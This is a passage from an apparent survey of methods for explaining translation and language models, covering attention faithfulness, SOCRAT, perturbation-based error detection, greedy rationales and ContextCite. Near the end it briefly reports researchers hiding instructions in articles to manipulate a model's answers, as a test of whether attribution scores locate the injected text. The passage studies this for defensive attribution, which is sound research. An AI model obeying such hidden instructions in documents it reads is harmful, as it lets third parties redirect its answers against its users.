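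In a translation that begins "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen", the prefix (the preceding target words) contributed a lot to the prediction of "gentlemen", and a gradient score identified "ladies" as the relevant word. Similarly, "by" depended on "begin" and "for" on "thanking". The model splits the surname "Burtone" into "bur", "t" and "one". It predicted the first piece almost entirely from the source, and the later pieces from the earlier ones as well as the source. When a word depended strongly on the prefix, the model's attention tended to fall on the final tokens of the source.

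Over the whole test set, 49.1% of prepositions and similar words had more than half of their attention on the final tokens, compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numbers. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that function words are more likely to show this pattern, but the share was only 9.4% for determiners such as "the" and 4.5% for auxiliary verbs, which are also function words.

They conclude that attention between the encoder and decoder is well suited to explaining translation models, even though it aligns words badly. Their results support the narrower claim that attention can indicate how much source information enters a prediction if the reader also knows the vector lengths. A separate method has to identify the important words in the prefix. The detailed comparison of attention and contributions rests largely on one sentence.

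Their method for improving the links can lower the error rate while making the links less faithful. Ignoring attention to the final tokens reduces the error rate for the word being produced from 47.7% to 39.3%, and giving more influence to heads with a larger effect on the output reduces it further, to 38.5%. For "gentlemen", the original link was wrong as a translation but showed that the model was mostly using the English prefix. The method replaces it with a link to some other German token, which loses this information.

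### Explaining words that come from the prefix

Li and colleagues extended prediction difference to the prefix by removing earlier output words in the same way. They called an output word source-driven if its largest score came from a source word and prefix-driven if it came from a word in the prefix. About 70% of the output words were source-driven.

The Chinese source for "Zheng He is a world famous navigator" has no word for "a". If the method can only choose a source word, it links "a" to the Chinese word for "navigator". When it can also choose from the English prefix, it links "a" to "is", which better explains why the article appears there. The prefix also helps explain "He". The corresponding Chinese word usually means "and", but the surname "Zheng" in the prefix suggests that it's part of a name.

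| AER (%) | Chinese: source-driven | Prefix-driven | German: source-driven | Prefix-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 33.0 | 63.3 | 33.9 | 65.2 |
| fast-align | 31.0 | 50.8 | 22.6 | 38.5 |

Prefix-driven words, to which Li and colleagues mainly attribute the translation model's poor alignments, are only part of the explanation. Many of these words are hard to align in general, since fast-align also does much worse on them. For translation from German, fast-align is clearly better than the model even on the source-driven words.

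Li and colleagues also found that wrong links and wrong translations often occur together. When the model had to continue an existing English translation of a Chinese sentence, its first choice was wrong for 34.9% of the words with correct links and 49.2% of those with wrong links. The difference was 18.6 points for source-driven words and 11.1 points for prefix-driven words. They say alignment errors are likely to lead to translation errors, but a rare or ambiguous source word could cause both, so correcting the link wouldn't necessarily improve the translation.

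Other methods trace contributions through the whole network. According to *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), Voita, Sennrich and Titov used layer-wise relevance propagation in 2021 to study how much the source and the prefix contribute under different training regimes and data conditions. Summing the relevance over the source words and over the prefix words gives the share of the score that the method attributes to each.

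ALTI+, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2022, traces the contributions of the source sentence and the target prefix through the layers of transformer models, including multilingual ones. It builds on attention rollout, which follows paths from one layer to the next. In the simplest version, if a vector takes half of its content from a second vector, which took 40% of its own from a certain word, this path contributes $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. Adding up all such paths accounts for words whose information moved to another position before reaching the output, which attention in a single layer misses.

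Both methods are relevant to hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have little to do with the source sentence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà describe hallucinations as an extreme example of the prefix's influence. A source share that stays low throughout a sentence would therefore be a reasonable warning sign, but a low share for a single word would not, because a correct "gentlemen" after "ladies and" also depends heavily on the prefix. A high share would not guarantee a correct translation, because a model can use the source and still translate it incorrectly.

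### Changing the attention weights

Another way to test faithfulness is to change the attention weights, as Jain and Wallace did with classifiers. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) did this in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* with a recurrent model that translates from German to English. In one sentence, the model attended mostly to "verfügbar" when it wrote "accessible", the correct translation. After they removed all attention from "verfügbar" and gave most of it to "alle" ("everyone"), the model still wrote "accessible".

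The attention weights were changed for one output word at a time, so later words were unaffected. The table gives the share of output words that stayed the same.

| Change to the attention weights | Function words (%) | Content words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them so that another word has the most | 33 | 6 |
| Make them all equal | 53 | 11 |
| Remove the largest | 52 | 15 |
| Any of the three changes above | 68 | 21 |
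| Set all of them to zero | 9 | 0 |
| Keep only the largest | 71 | 83 |

Function words such as "the" and "of" stayed the same more often after the changes, probably because they depend more on the prefix. But most still depended on some information from the source, since only commas stayed the same when all the weights were zero. The symbol that ends the translation stayed the same in 94% of cases, so attention is a poor guide to why a model stopped too early.

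Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention alone can't reliably explain a translation model's decisions, and note that 68% and 21% are lower limits because a wider search might find more weights that leave the word unchanged. Their results for content words are more favourable to attention than this conclusion suggests. For 79% of these words, all three changes to the weights produced a different word, while the most-attended position alone was enough to preserve 83%. That position therefore usually matters, although its vector may contain information from other words.

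Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection about classifiers also applies here, because the model might never produce the altered weights itself. This makes both outcomes harder to interpret. A word may change because it depended on the original position, or because equal weights gave the decoder a mixture it never learned to handle.

*Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021) turns such tests into a measure of faithfulness. Attention is faithful by this measure only if altering the weights that are crucial for a prediction changes the prediction. The paper also proposes a training objective that improves faithfulness by this measure, and reports that the objective doesn't reduce translation quality and sometimes improves it. As with UNIREX, the improvement applies to the newly trained model, not to the attention weights of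 existing models.

### Translation by large language models

Many large language models have no separate encoder. They receive the instructions and the source sentence in one prompt and continue the text with the translation. The same attention mechanism therefore covers the instructions, the source and the translation so far, and its weights sum to one over all of them.

*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) uses this attention for simultaneous speech translation, where a system has to decide how much it can safely translate before the speaker has finished. Few of the many attention heads in its Gemma model are useful for linking words. To find them, the researchers had GPT-5-mini align the words in a set of translated sentences, then measured how often each head's most-attended source word matched these alignments. They kept the best eight heads for each language pair. Most of these heads were close together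 in the later layers.

Even these heads put little attention on the source. In 78 diagnostic examples, 17% of the attention went to source words, including 8% to words that the system could not yet use. Another 81% went to other parts of the prompt, and 2% to a tentative continuation of the translation. The system uses only the attention on the source. This is sensible for deciding when to translate, but it can mislead someone who wants an explanation. If a head gives one source word 4% of its attention and all other source words 1% together, the first word has 80% of the attention to the source, even though 95% of the head's attention went elsewhere.

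The researchers chose heads that agree with GPT-5-mini's alignments, so good alignments from these heads are expected. These alignments don't show that the model relied on the selected heads more than on the many others that failed the test. To find that out, researchers would have to change or switch off the selected heads and check whether the translation changes.

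## Input-output associations found by perturbing the input

Most of the methods for translation models need attention weights, gradients or output probabilities, but a commercial translation service may return only text. Its users can still change the source sentence and see which words of the translation change. In *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) built a method called SOCRAT on this idea. It treats the translator as a black box, which people can query but not inspect.

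SOCRAT makes many variants of the input sentence and collects the black box's output for each. It then estimates how strongly each original output word depends on each original input word. Finally, it divides the resulting links into groups, each connecting some input words with some output words.

### Making variants of a sentence

LIME makes its altered copies by leaving out random words, which often breaks the sentence. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted variants that stay close to normal language, so they used a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a sentence into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the sentence from them. In the variational kind, the encoder gives a centre $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma$ for each number, and the decoder has to rebuild the sentence from a point $z$ drawn at random around the centre. Training maximises

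$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the distribution of points for sentence $x$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. Because the points are noisy, nearby points have to produce similar sentences. The second term keeps the points for all sentences close to a common centre, which leaves fewer gaps where the decoder would produce nonsense.

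The network represented each sentence with 400 numbers and was trained on 10 million English sentences. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola left out the noise and the second term during the first pass through the data, then phased them in. If the second term is strong from the start, a decoder can learn to ignore $z$ and write any plausible sentence.

To make variants of a sentence, the program encodes it, draws new points and decodes them:

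$$\tilde{z} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \text{diag}(\alpha \sigma))$$

The setting $\alpha$ multiplies the variance, so a value of 4 doubles the typical distance from the centre. With little noise, "Students said they looked forward to his class" became "Students said they looked forward to his history" and "Students said they looked around to his class". With the most noise, the same sentence became "What said they can miss them as too". A low $\alpha$ leaves most words unchanged, which gives no information about them. A high $\alpha$ changes more words but damages the sentence.

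### One regression for each output word

The black box translates every variant, and the program records which original words remain in it. For the variant "Students know they looked forward to his meal", the record $\phi(\tilde{x})$ is (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), because "said" and "class" are gone. The new words "know" and "meal" have no entries.

For every word $y_j$ of the original translation, a logistic regression then predicts whether the word appears in the translation $\tilde{y}$ of a variant:

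$$P(y_j \in \tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \sigma\big(\theta_j \cdot \phi(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\theta_{ij}$, the weight of input word $i$, measures how much that word's presence raises the chance that $y_j$ appears in the output. LIME fits a similar surrogate to a classifier's probability. SOCRAT needs only the output text, because it checks whether a word appears there.

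The regression is Bayesian, so it returns an uncertainty along with each weight. Suppose 50 of 100 variants keep "class", and "Klasse" appears in 45 of their translations but in only 5 of the other 50. An ordinary regression on this one word, with a constant term, gives a weight of 4.4 with a standard error of 0.7. If instead 90 variants keep "class", and "Klasse" appears in 81 of their translations but in only 1 of the other 10, the weight is again 4.4, but the standard error is 1.1 because only 10 variants lack the word.

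### Dividing the links into groups

The weights form a graph that links every input word to every output word. A ten-word sentence with a ten-word translation has 100 links, which is too many to read. Single links can also be the wrong unit of explanation. For example, "looked forward to" can be translated into German as "freuten sich auf", where no single word translates "forward".

SOCRAT therefore divides the graph into groups so that the links it has to cut between groups have the lowest total weight. Take an input with words a and b, an output with words c and d, and these weights:

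| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Grouping a with c and b with d cuts the links ad and bc, whose weights add up to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Grouping a with d and b with c cuts ac and bd, whose weights add up to 2.0 + 1.8 = 3.8, so the first division is clearly better. Putting all four words in a single group would cut no links, so the user has to set the number of groups and limits on their size.

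The program also allows for errors in the weights. With $w_{ij}$ for a weight, $\hat{a}_{ij}$ for its uncertainty, and $c_{ij} = 1$ if the division cuts the link, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} c_{ij} + \max_{|S| \le \Gamma} \sum_{(i,j) \in S} \hat{a}_{ij} c_{ij}$$

The second part, given here for whole numbers $\Gamma$, is the most the total could increase if up to $\Gamma$ of the cut links were stronger than estimated. If every weight in the example has an uncertainty of 0.2 and $\Gamma$ is 1, the totals are 0.7 and 4.0, so the first division is still better. But if the uncertainty of ad is 4.0, the first division's total is 4.5 and the second's is lower.

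In the last case, the program puts a and d in one group because the link between them might be strong, although its estimated weight is only 0.3. A reader who sees only the groups could mistake this for evidence that d depends on a.

Finding the exact best division of a large graph can take a very long time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let the solver stop slightly short of the optimum, which made it faster by orders of magnitude and hardly changed the groups.

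### From pronunciation to gendered translations

The first experiment tested SOCRAT on mapping the letters of an English word to its sounds, a task with known answers. In "phone", for example, "p" and "h" together produce the first sound. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared SOCRAT's links with hand-made alignments for 100 words. Its alignment error rate was about ten points higher than that of an aligner trained on the whole pronunciation dictionary, which is respectable for a method that explains one word at a time. The experiment doesn't test the sentence autoencoder, which the other four experiments used.

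The second experiment used three English-to-German translators: Microsoft's Azure service, a small neural model with attention, and a native German speaker. The speaker received the altered English sentences without context and had to translate them in one go. Using a person shows how little access SOCRAT needs, since a person has no attention weights or gradients to inspect. But the speaker had to translate word for word when a sentence made no sense, which creates links between single words that might be absent from their normal translations.

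Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then used SOCRAT to examine the replies of a weak dialogue system. Such systems are hard for the regression if they tend to give stock replies. When a system answers "I don't know" to almost every variant, the words of the reply never disappear, so the regression has no differences to explain.

The fourth experiment is the most convincing because the researchers planted the association SOCRAT was supposed to find. They trained an English-to-French model on data in which "however" was paired with informal French, which uses "tu" for "you". SOCRAT linked "however" to the informal words in the model's translation. A bilingual reader would see no reason for this link, so it is a useful sign of a fault in the training data.

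The last experiment looked for a similar fault in a real system. French often requires a masculine or feminine form where English leaves a person's gender open, so Azure had to choose one. SOCRAT's links suggested which English words were connected with that choice, but in this case nobody outside Microsoft could check them against the training data.

Apart from the 100 pronunciations, the evidence consists of a few chosen examples. They don't show how often SOCRAT would miss a planted association, or how often it would report one in a model that has none.

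### Whether the links are causal

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the grouped words as "causally related". This has some basis, since the program changes the input itself instead of comparing sentences that people happened to write. If a translator always gives the same output for the same input, any difference between two of its translations must come from the difference between the two inputs. But it is difficult to assign the effect to a particular word, because the variants usually differ from the original in several places.

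One variant of the sentence about students, "Some students said they really went to his class", lacks "looked" and "forward" and adds "some", "really" and "went". If the German verb changes, the regression can attribute the change only to the missing words, because the record has no entries for the new ones. Words that tend to disappear together are also hard to tell apart. If "looked" and "forward" were missing from exactly the same variants, the data could not separate their effects, and a prior that treats both alike would give each half of the weight even if only one mattered. Grouping reduces this problem when the words belong to one phrase, but not when they are unrelated.

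Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, are more careful about this distinction. They build a graph of a black box's predictions and interpretable features, allowing for unmeasured common causes. The graph may indicate which features could cause a prediction and which merely accompany it. SOCRAT goes from regressions to links without a comparable step.

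The regression also assumes that each input word contributes separately to the log-odds of an output word. Suppose an output word appears when exactly one of two input words is present. If the variants cover all four combinations equally often, both input words get a weight of zero, even though adding or removing either one always changes whether the output word appears.

The records omit word order. "The dog chased the cat" is "Der Hund jagte die Katze" in German, and "The cat chased the dog" is "Die Katze jagte den Hund". Both English sentences contain the same words, so their records are identical, but "der" in the first translation becomes "den" in the second. The regression can only model this difference as chance.

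Training gives a translation model little guidance on broken variants such as "What said they can miss them as too", which is the problem Hase and colleagues describe for removal tests. Because the black box produces a new translation for every variant, an output word may also disappear only because an earlier output word changed. SOCRAT's graph has no links between output words to represent this, but *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) adds them.

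SOCRAT's links are therefore best read as associations, because its perturbations change too many things at once to establish the effect of each word.

### Replacing one word at a time

The obvious remedy is to change one word of the input and keep the rest. Dinh and Niehues (2023) do this in *Perturbation-based QE* to predict which words of a translation are wrong, without comparing it to a human translation. Their method doesn't build on SOCRAT, but like SOCRAT it needs only the output text. They tested it on complete test sets.

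They start from the idea that a translated word is suspect if it depends on too many source words. In "My friend has a Ph.D. degree, and now she is a professor", the German "Freundin" should depend only on "friend", which gives the meaning, and "she", which gives the gender. The method has four steps:

1. A language model hides one source word and proposes 30 replacements that fit the sentence.
2. The black box translates all 30 versions, and a program aligns each with the original translation.
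3. The program checks how each original output word varies. With the settings for German, a word that stays the same in more than 95% of the versions doesn't depend on the replaced word. A word with a different form in more than 90% of them is its direct translation. Anything in between counts as influenced by it.
4. After doing this for every content word, the program marks an output word as wrong if more than two source words influence it, not counting the one it translates.

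SOCRAT's weights don't distinguish a word's direct translation from output words that depend on it only as context. SOCRAT also requires 360 translations for a source sentence with 12 content words.

In one example, a translation model used the feminine "Haushälterin" for a housekeeper later referred to as "he". Replacing "he" didn't change the German word, but replacing "chief", "gave", "tip", "was" or "helpful" sometimes did. In another, the model translated "coach" as a sports trainer instead of a bus. Replacing "offer" with "rent" or "reserve" corrected this. Replacing "going" with "traveling" or "wandering" also worked, but replacing it with other verbs of movement did not, so the choice evidently depended on a few specific words.

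To measure how well the method predicts errors, Dinh and Niehues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guessing. They compare the method with the translator's own word probabilities and with a model trained on human error labels, which covered German and Chinese but not Japanese or Czech.

| Correlation with human labels | German | Chinese | Japanese | Czech |
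|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator's probabilities | 0.241 | 0.149 | 0.112 | 0.257 |
| Model trained on labels | 0.370 | 0.247 | 0.131 | 0.273 |
| One-word replacements | 0.287 | 0.180 | 0.218 | 0.270 |

The replacement method did better than the probability method in every language, but worse than the trained model in languages with labeled training data. It did much better on errors that the trained model had not been trained on. The next table shows the share of gender and word-sense errors that each method found in German translations by an ordinary translation model and by Flan-UL2, a large language model.

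| Errors found (%) | Gender: ordinary | Gender: Flan-UL2 | Sense: ordinary | Sense: Flan-UL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator's probabilities | 17.5 | 42.9 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Model trained on labels | 2.1 | 6.5 | 29.0 | 17.7 |
| One-word replacements | 39.1 | 65.8 | 33.9 | 70.9 |

A method could find many errors by marking most words as wrong. Dinh and Niehues rule this out by noting that all the methods had similar precision. Precision was similar for gender errors, where 3% to 5% of the marked words were gender errors, though the others may have been wrong in different ways. But for word-sense errors by the ordinary model, the trained model's precision was three times as high (2.8% against 0.9%).

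These scores show that counting influences helps to find bad translations. They are only indirect evidence that the individual influences are correct, since the count could be useful even if the program attributed some of them to the wrong source words. Changing one word at a time misses evidence that occurs twice, such as "he" and "his" in the same sentence, just as deleting single words from a review does.

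*Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023) applies LIME to speech recognition one output sound at a time, using the presence or absence of that sound as the label, much like SOCRAT's separate regressions. One version limits the changes by time, altering only the audio in a sliding window. This suits speech recognition because each sound depends mainly on nearby audio, but in translation a word can depend on a source word at the other end of the sentence.

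### Scoring a fixed reply

*Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (Tuan, Pryor and colleagues, 2021) cites SOCRAT but argues that alignment suits translation better than conversation. "Good. Thank you for asking." is a natural reply to "How are you today?", yet hardly any of its words correspond to words in the question. The paper's method, LERG, uses the model's probabilities to keep the output fixed while it perturbs the input, so it can't explain a service that returns only text.

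The program takes a reply that a person wrote and measures how likely the model considers each of its words. It then drops random words from the question. In the better of two versions, the score for input word $i$ and reply word $j$ is the average effect of putting word $i$ back into $m$ such shortened questions $\tilde{x}$:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{\tilde{x}} \left[\log p(y_j \mid \tilde{x} \cup x_i,\, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - \log p(y_j \mid \tilde{x},\, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})\right]$$

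The earlier words of the reply stay fixed, so they can't cause a change in the probability of $y_j$. The logarithm makes scores comparable across reply words. If putting an input word back doubles one reply word's probability from 0.4 to 0.8 and another's from 0.01 to 0.02, the differences are 0.4 and 0.01, but both scores are 0.69.

Tuan and colleagues tested LERG on two models trained on everyday conversations. One version of LERG did 12.8% better than a corresponding Shapley method when they deleted the top-ranked words, and 5.1% better when they kept only those words. They also asked people to pick the right reply from four after seeing only the top 20% of the words in a prompt, using 200 longer prompts.

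| Method | Correct replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention | 34.8 |
| Random words | 36.2 |
| Gradients | 42.5 |
| LIME | 46.4 |
| Shapley method | 53.7 |
| LERG | 56.0 |

Tuan and colleagues compare LERG's result with the 25% that guessing would give, but random words already led to 36%. Each method received 600 answers, so LERG's lead of 2.4 points over the Shapley method could easily be chance, although Tuan and colleagues call it significant. Its lead over LIME is less likely to be chance. LERG explains the probability the model assigns to a human reply, which may be quite different from the reply the model would write.

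LERG also drops SOCRAT's grouping step, and one of its errors shows why that step was useful. LERG linked "carry" separately to "bags", "suitcases" and "luggage", but Tuan and colleagues say a complete explanation should have kept "carry-on luggage" together.

### How little is known about SOCRAT's accuracy

Few researchers have built directly on SOCRAT. The 2023 survey *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* identified only two relevant papers on machine translation, including SOCRAT. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also mentions SOCRAT but tests four other methods.

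Their test takes the words that a method ranks highest, from both the source and the target prefix, and trains a new model to predict the translator's next word from these alone. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the new model has left to choose from. For a transformer, it was 5.5 with prediction difference, which removes one word at a time, 10.7 with gradient size, 13.8 with attention, and 119.5 with gradient times input. As with ROAR, the new model could learn from words that the translator did not use. When Li, Liu and colleagues used the translator itself instead of a new model, all the scores were much worse, but prediction difference still scored best, at 54.3 against 193.4 for the next best method.

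This result favours removing one word at a time over attention and gradients. It doesn't extend to SOCRAT, which alters several words together and has no access to probabilities. Comparing them on the same sentences would be easy, because SOCRAT also ranks source words for every output word.

### What text alone still makes possible

Large language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, a difficulty that SOCRAT's experiments largely avoided. A word that disappears from the answer after a change in the prompt might have disappeared without the change. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) therefore defines a word's importance by how much a small change to it alters the whole distribution of answers. If a word appears in 6 of 10 answers to the original prompt and 4 of 10 answers to the altered one, the difference could easily be due to chance.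 If it appears in 600 of 1,000 answers to the original and 400 of 1,000 answers to the altered one, chance is not a reasonable explanation.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) also compares distributions of answers. It fits a weighted linear regression that predicts how far the answers shift based on which prompt words were kept, and it has been applied to commercial models such as Claude 2.1. Its weights measure each prompt word's effect on the whole answer, so unlike SOCRAT, it can't link a prompt word to a particular word of the answer. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) likewise converts each output text into a number before applying methods such as LIME.

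All these methods need many queries, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes perturbation as prohibitively demanding for generated text. Testing one specific suspicion takes far fewer queries. For example, to check the link between "however" and informal French, someone could translate 200 English sentences that contain "you", with and without "However" at the beginning, and count how often "tu" appears. If it appears in 60 translations with the word and 10 without, adding "However" caused the difference, provided that repeated translations of the same sentence don't vary by nearly as much. This test needs no autoencoder, regression or graph, but someone has to suspect "however" first. SOCRAT's links can suggest which associations to test.

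## Tracing each generated word to the text before it

SOCRAT links the words of a translation to the words of its source, but not to the words already generated. An explanation of a language model must include those words too, because the context for each new word is the prompt and everything the model has written since. As in translation, each generated word also needs its own explanation, because each may depend on different parts of the context.

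*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Deng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news report that begins "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the constitutionality". To predict "constitutionality", the language model GPT-2 needs only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the".

Select-then-predict models can't easily provide such rationales. Their guarantee requires a predictor that receives only the selected words, but a sequence model reuses the vectors of earlier words for every later prediction. If the ninth word's vector contains information from that word's rationale, the tenth prediction can use it indirectly. Recomputing all vectors for each prediction would prevent this, but a transformer's computation would then grow with the cube of the text's length instead of its square. A 100-word text would take about 100 times as much computation.

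### Searching for the smallest sufficient context

Vafa and colleagues therefore explain a single existing model. With $y_t$ for the word to explain and $y_S$ for a subset $S$ of the words before it, they look for

$$\min_S |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{y'} p(y' \mid y_S) = y_t$$

The rationale for a generated word is the smallest set of earlier words the model can use alone and still rank that word first. For a translation model, the set can include words from both the source text and the translation so far.

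Trying every subset is impossible for long texts, since even 20 earlier words have more than a million subsets. Greedy rationalization, the method of Vafa and colleagues, starts with no words. It tries adding each available word, keeps the one that raises the probability of $y_t$ the most, and repeats until $y_t$ is the model's top prediction. Finding a rationale of three words among 20 takes at most 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 trials.

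In their illustration, the next word is "bark" and the search has already selected "dogs". The last column of the table gives their probabilities for the second step, but those for the first step are invented.

| Word tried | Probability of "bark" from this word alone | Together with "dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.10 | – |
| loud | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| hungry | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| the | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| and | 0.01 | 0.03 |

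The search adds "loud". If no other next word has a probability above 0.41, the search stops, and the rationale is "loud" and "dogs". If the model gives "howl" a probability of 0.45, the search adds a third word.

A greedy search can miss the smallest set because it never removes a word it has added. Suppose a model would predict "Tokyo" from "Japan" and "capital" alone. If "sushi" is the best single clue, the search starts with "sushi" and may then need both of the other words.

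### Preparing the model for missing words

GPT-2 was trained on text without gaps, so its predictions from scattered words can be meaningless. When Vafa and colleagues gave it only the word "the", in a position other than the first, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again.

A model predicting from incomplete text should average over everything the missing words could have been. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial language in which 17 random binary digits precede a final digit that repeats the majority. If a model is given only three of the 17 digits and all are ones, it should assign a probability of 0.79 to the final digit being a one, because the other 14 could still make zeros the majority. A model trained in the ordinary way predicted well from the complete sequence but was overconfident on such fragments.

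The remedy is to continue training the model on copies of texts with random words left out, much as Hase and colleagues did for classifiers. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of GPT-2 this way on a single graphics processor, and its predictions on complete texts did not get worse. However, the rationales explain the fine-tuned model, not the original one.

### How short and how relevant the rationales are

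In their first language modelling experiment, Vafa and colleagues used prompts that contained an irrelevant sentence. One prompt mentions a flight to Japan, then has a bracketed remark about a dream, and ends with "I was staying in the capital,". The researchers kept only prompts for which GPT-2 made the same prediction with and without the irrelevant sentence. For the other methods, they added words in order of score until the model predicted the right word.

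| Method | Average length | Length relative to the shortest possible | Rationales without irrelevant words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 22.5 | 4.1 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 | 13 |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Greedy search | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43 |

The third column comes from an exhaustive search on 40 examples. Nearly all rationales from every method included the essential word, such as "Japan". The greedy search found much shorter rationales, but 57% of them still contained a word from the sentence that made no difference to the prediction.

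The comparison favours the greedy search because it directly optimises the length of a sufficient set. The other methods rank all words once, so a single necessary word near the bottom of the ranking brings in every word above it. A second experiment compared the methods' rationales with human ones. For 107 story passages, one person ranked the words by how much they help to guess the last word, and another saw them one by one until the guess was right. The greedy rationales matched the human ones best, with an F1 of 0.35 against 0.28 for attention averaged over all layers. After only five words, however, attention had the higher F1.

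For translation, Vafa and colleagues joined two unrelated German sentences at a time and joined their English translations in the same order. A rationale for a word in one translation should not contain words from the other sentence or its translation. Greedy rationales contained an average of 0.12 source words from the wrong sentence, compared with 0.40 for rationales chosen by gradient size. Slightly more of the greedy rationales contained at least one such word (9% compared with 6%), but those that did contained fewer of them on average.

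On 500 sentence pairs with human alignments, the greedy search had an alignment error rate of 78%, compared with 82% for the best other methods. These rates are high because people link an output word to one or two source words, while even the greedy rationales contained 4.9 on average. When only the first source word counted, the greedy search agreed with the human links 64% of the time and averaged attention did so 66% of the time, so the greedy search's advantage comes mainly from stopping early.

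### Attributing a statement to the sentences behind it

Searching for a rationale for every word is impractical when someone asks a language model a question about a long article. The reader usually wants to know which sentences of the article led to a particular statement in the answer. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this problem context attribution and distinguish it from citation, which should support a statement rather than identify what caused the model to make it. For example, a sentence that the model misreads can cause a false statement without supporting it. A sentence can also support a statement without having influenced it, if the model already knew the fact from its training.

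Their method, ContextCite, splits the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and works much like LIME:

1. It removes a random selection of sources, keeping each with a probability of one half. A mask $v$ records which ones remain.
2. It computes the probability $f(v)$ that the model would give the original statement from this reduced context. The model doesn't write a new answer.
3. It repeats this, usually 32 times, and fits a linear surrogate to the log-odds of the probabilities:

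$$\min_{w,\,b} \sum_{i} \left(\log\frac{f(v_i)}{1 - f(v_i)} - b - w \cdot v_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The weight $w_j$ is the attribution score of source $j$. The last term, the LASSO penalty, sets most weights to exactly zero. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 removals could not have determined their weights without this penalty. Two of the sentences accounted for most of the response. If a statement depends on only $k$ of the $d$ sources, the number of removals needed grows roughly with $k \log d$, so doubling the context from 100 to 200 sentences requires only about 15% more removals.

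According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the method takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response. The passes can run in parallel, and the same 32 can be used for every statement in the response. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, a set of questions about such articles, average about 166 sentences, so removing one sentence at a time would take about 167 passes for an average article.

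### Two tests of the scores

One test measures how much the log-probability of the statement drops when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are removed. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.005, the drop is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. This is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, which suits long statements because the probability of their exact wording is often tiny.

The other test, the linear datamodeling score, measures how well the scores predict the effects of new random removals. The prediction for a reduced context is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain, and the test result is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. If the predictions for four reduced contexts are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the actual probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the predictions put the last two contexts in the wrong order and the correlation is 0.8.

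Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. ContextCite, using 32 removals, matched or beat attention, gradient size, sentence similarity and removing one source at a time. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. ContextCite predicted the effects of removals less accurately when the sources were single words, perhaps because a statement depends on many words at once.

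The researchers also hid instructions in articles to manipulate the model's answer. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score in more than 95% of cases, although the handwritten set had only 20 examples. In one failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, a town in New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a man who had set himself on fire in protest. The model also refused when the article contained no hidden instruction, so the attribution was probably right.

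Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention this problem and a more serious one that arises when several sources contain the same information.

### Why two copies can hide each other

Suppose an article contains the sentence "The museum opened in 1932" twice, and a model answers "1932" when asked for the year. With invented probabilities:

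| Copies in the context | Probability of "1932" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Only the first | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Only the second | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 |

Removing one copy at a time gives each copy a score of $\log 0.95 - \log 0.95 = 0$. A reader would conclude that the model answered from memory, although the answer depends almost entirely on the article.

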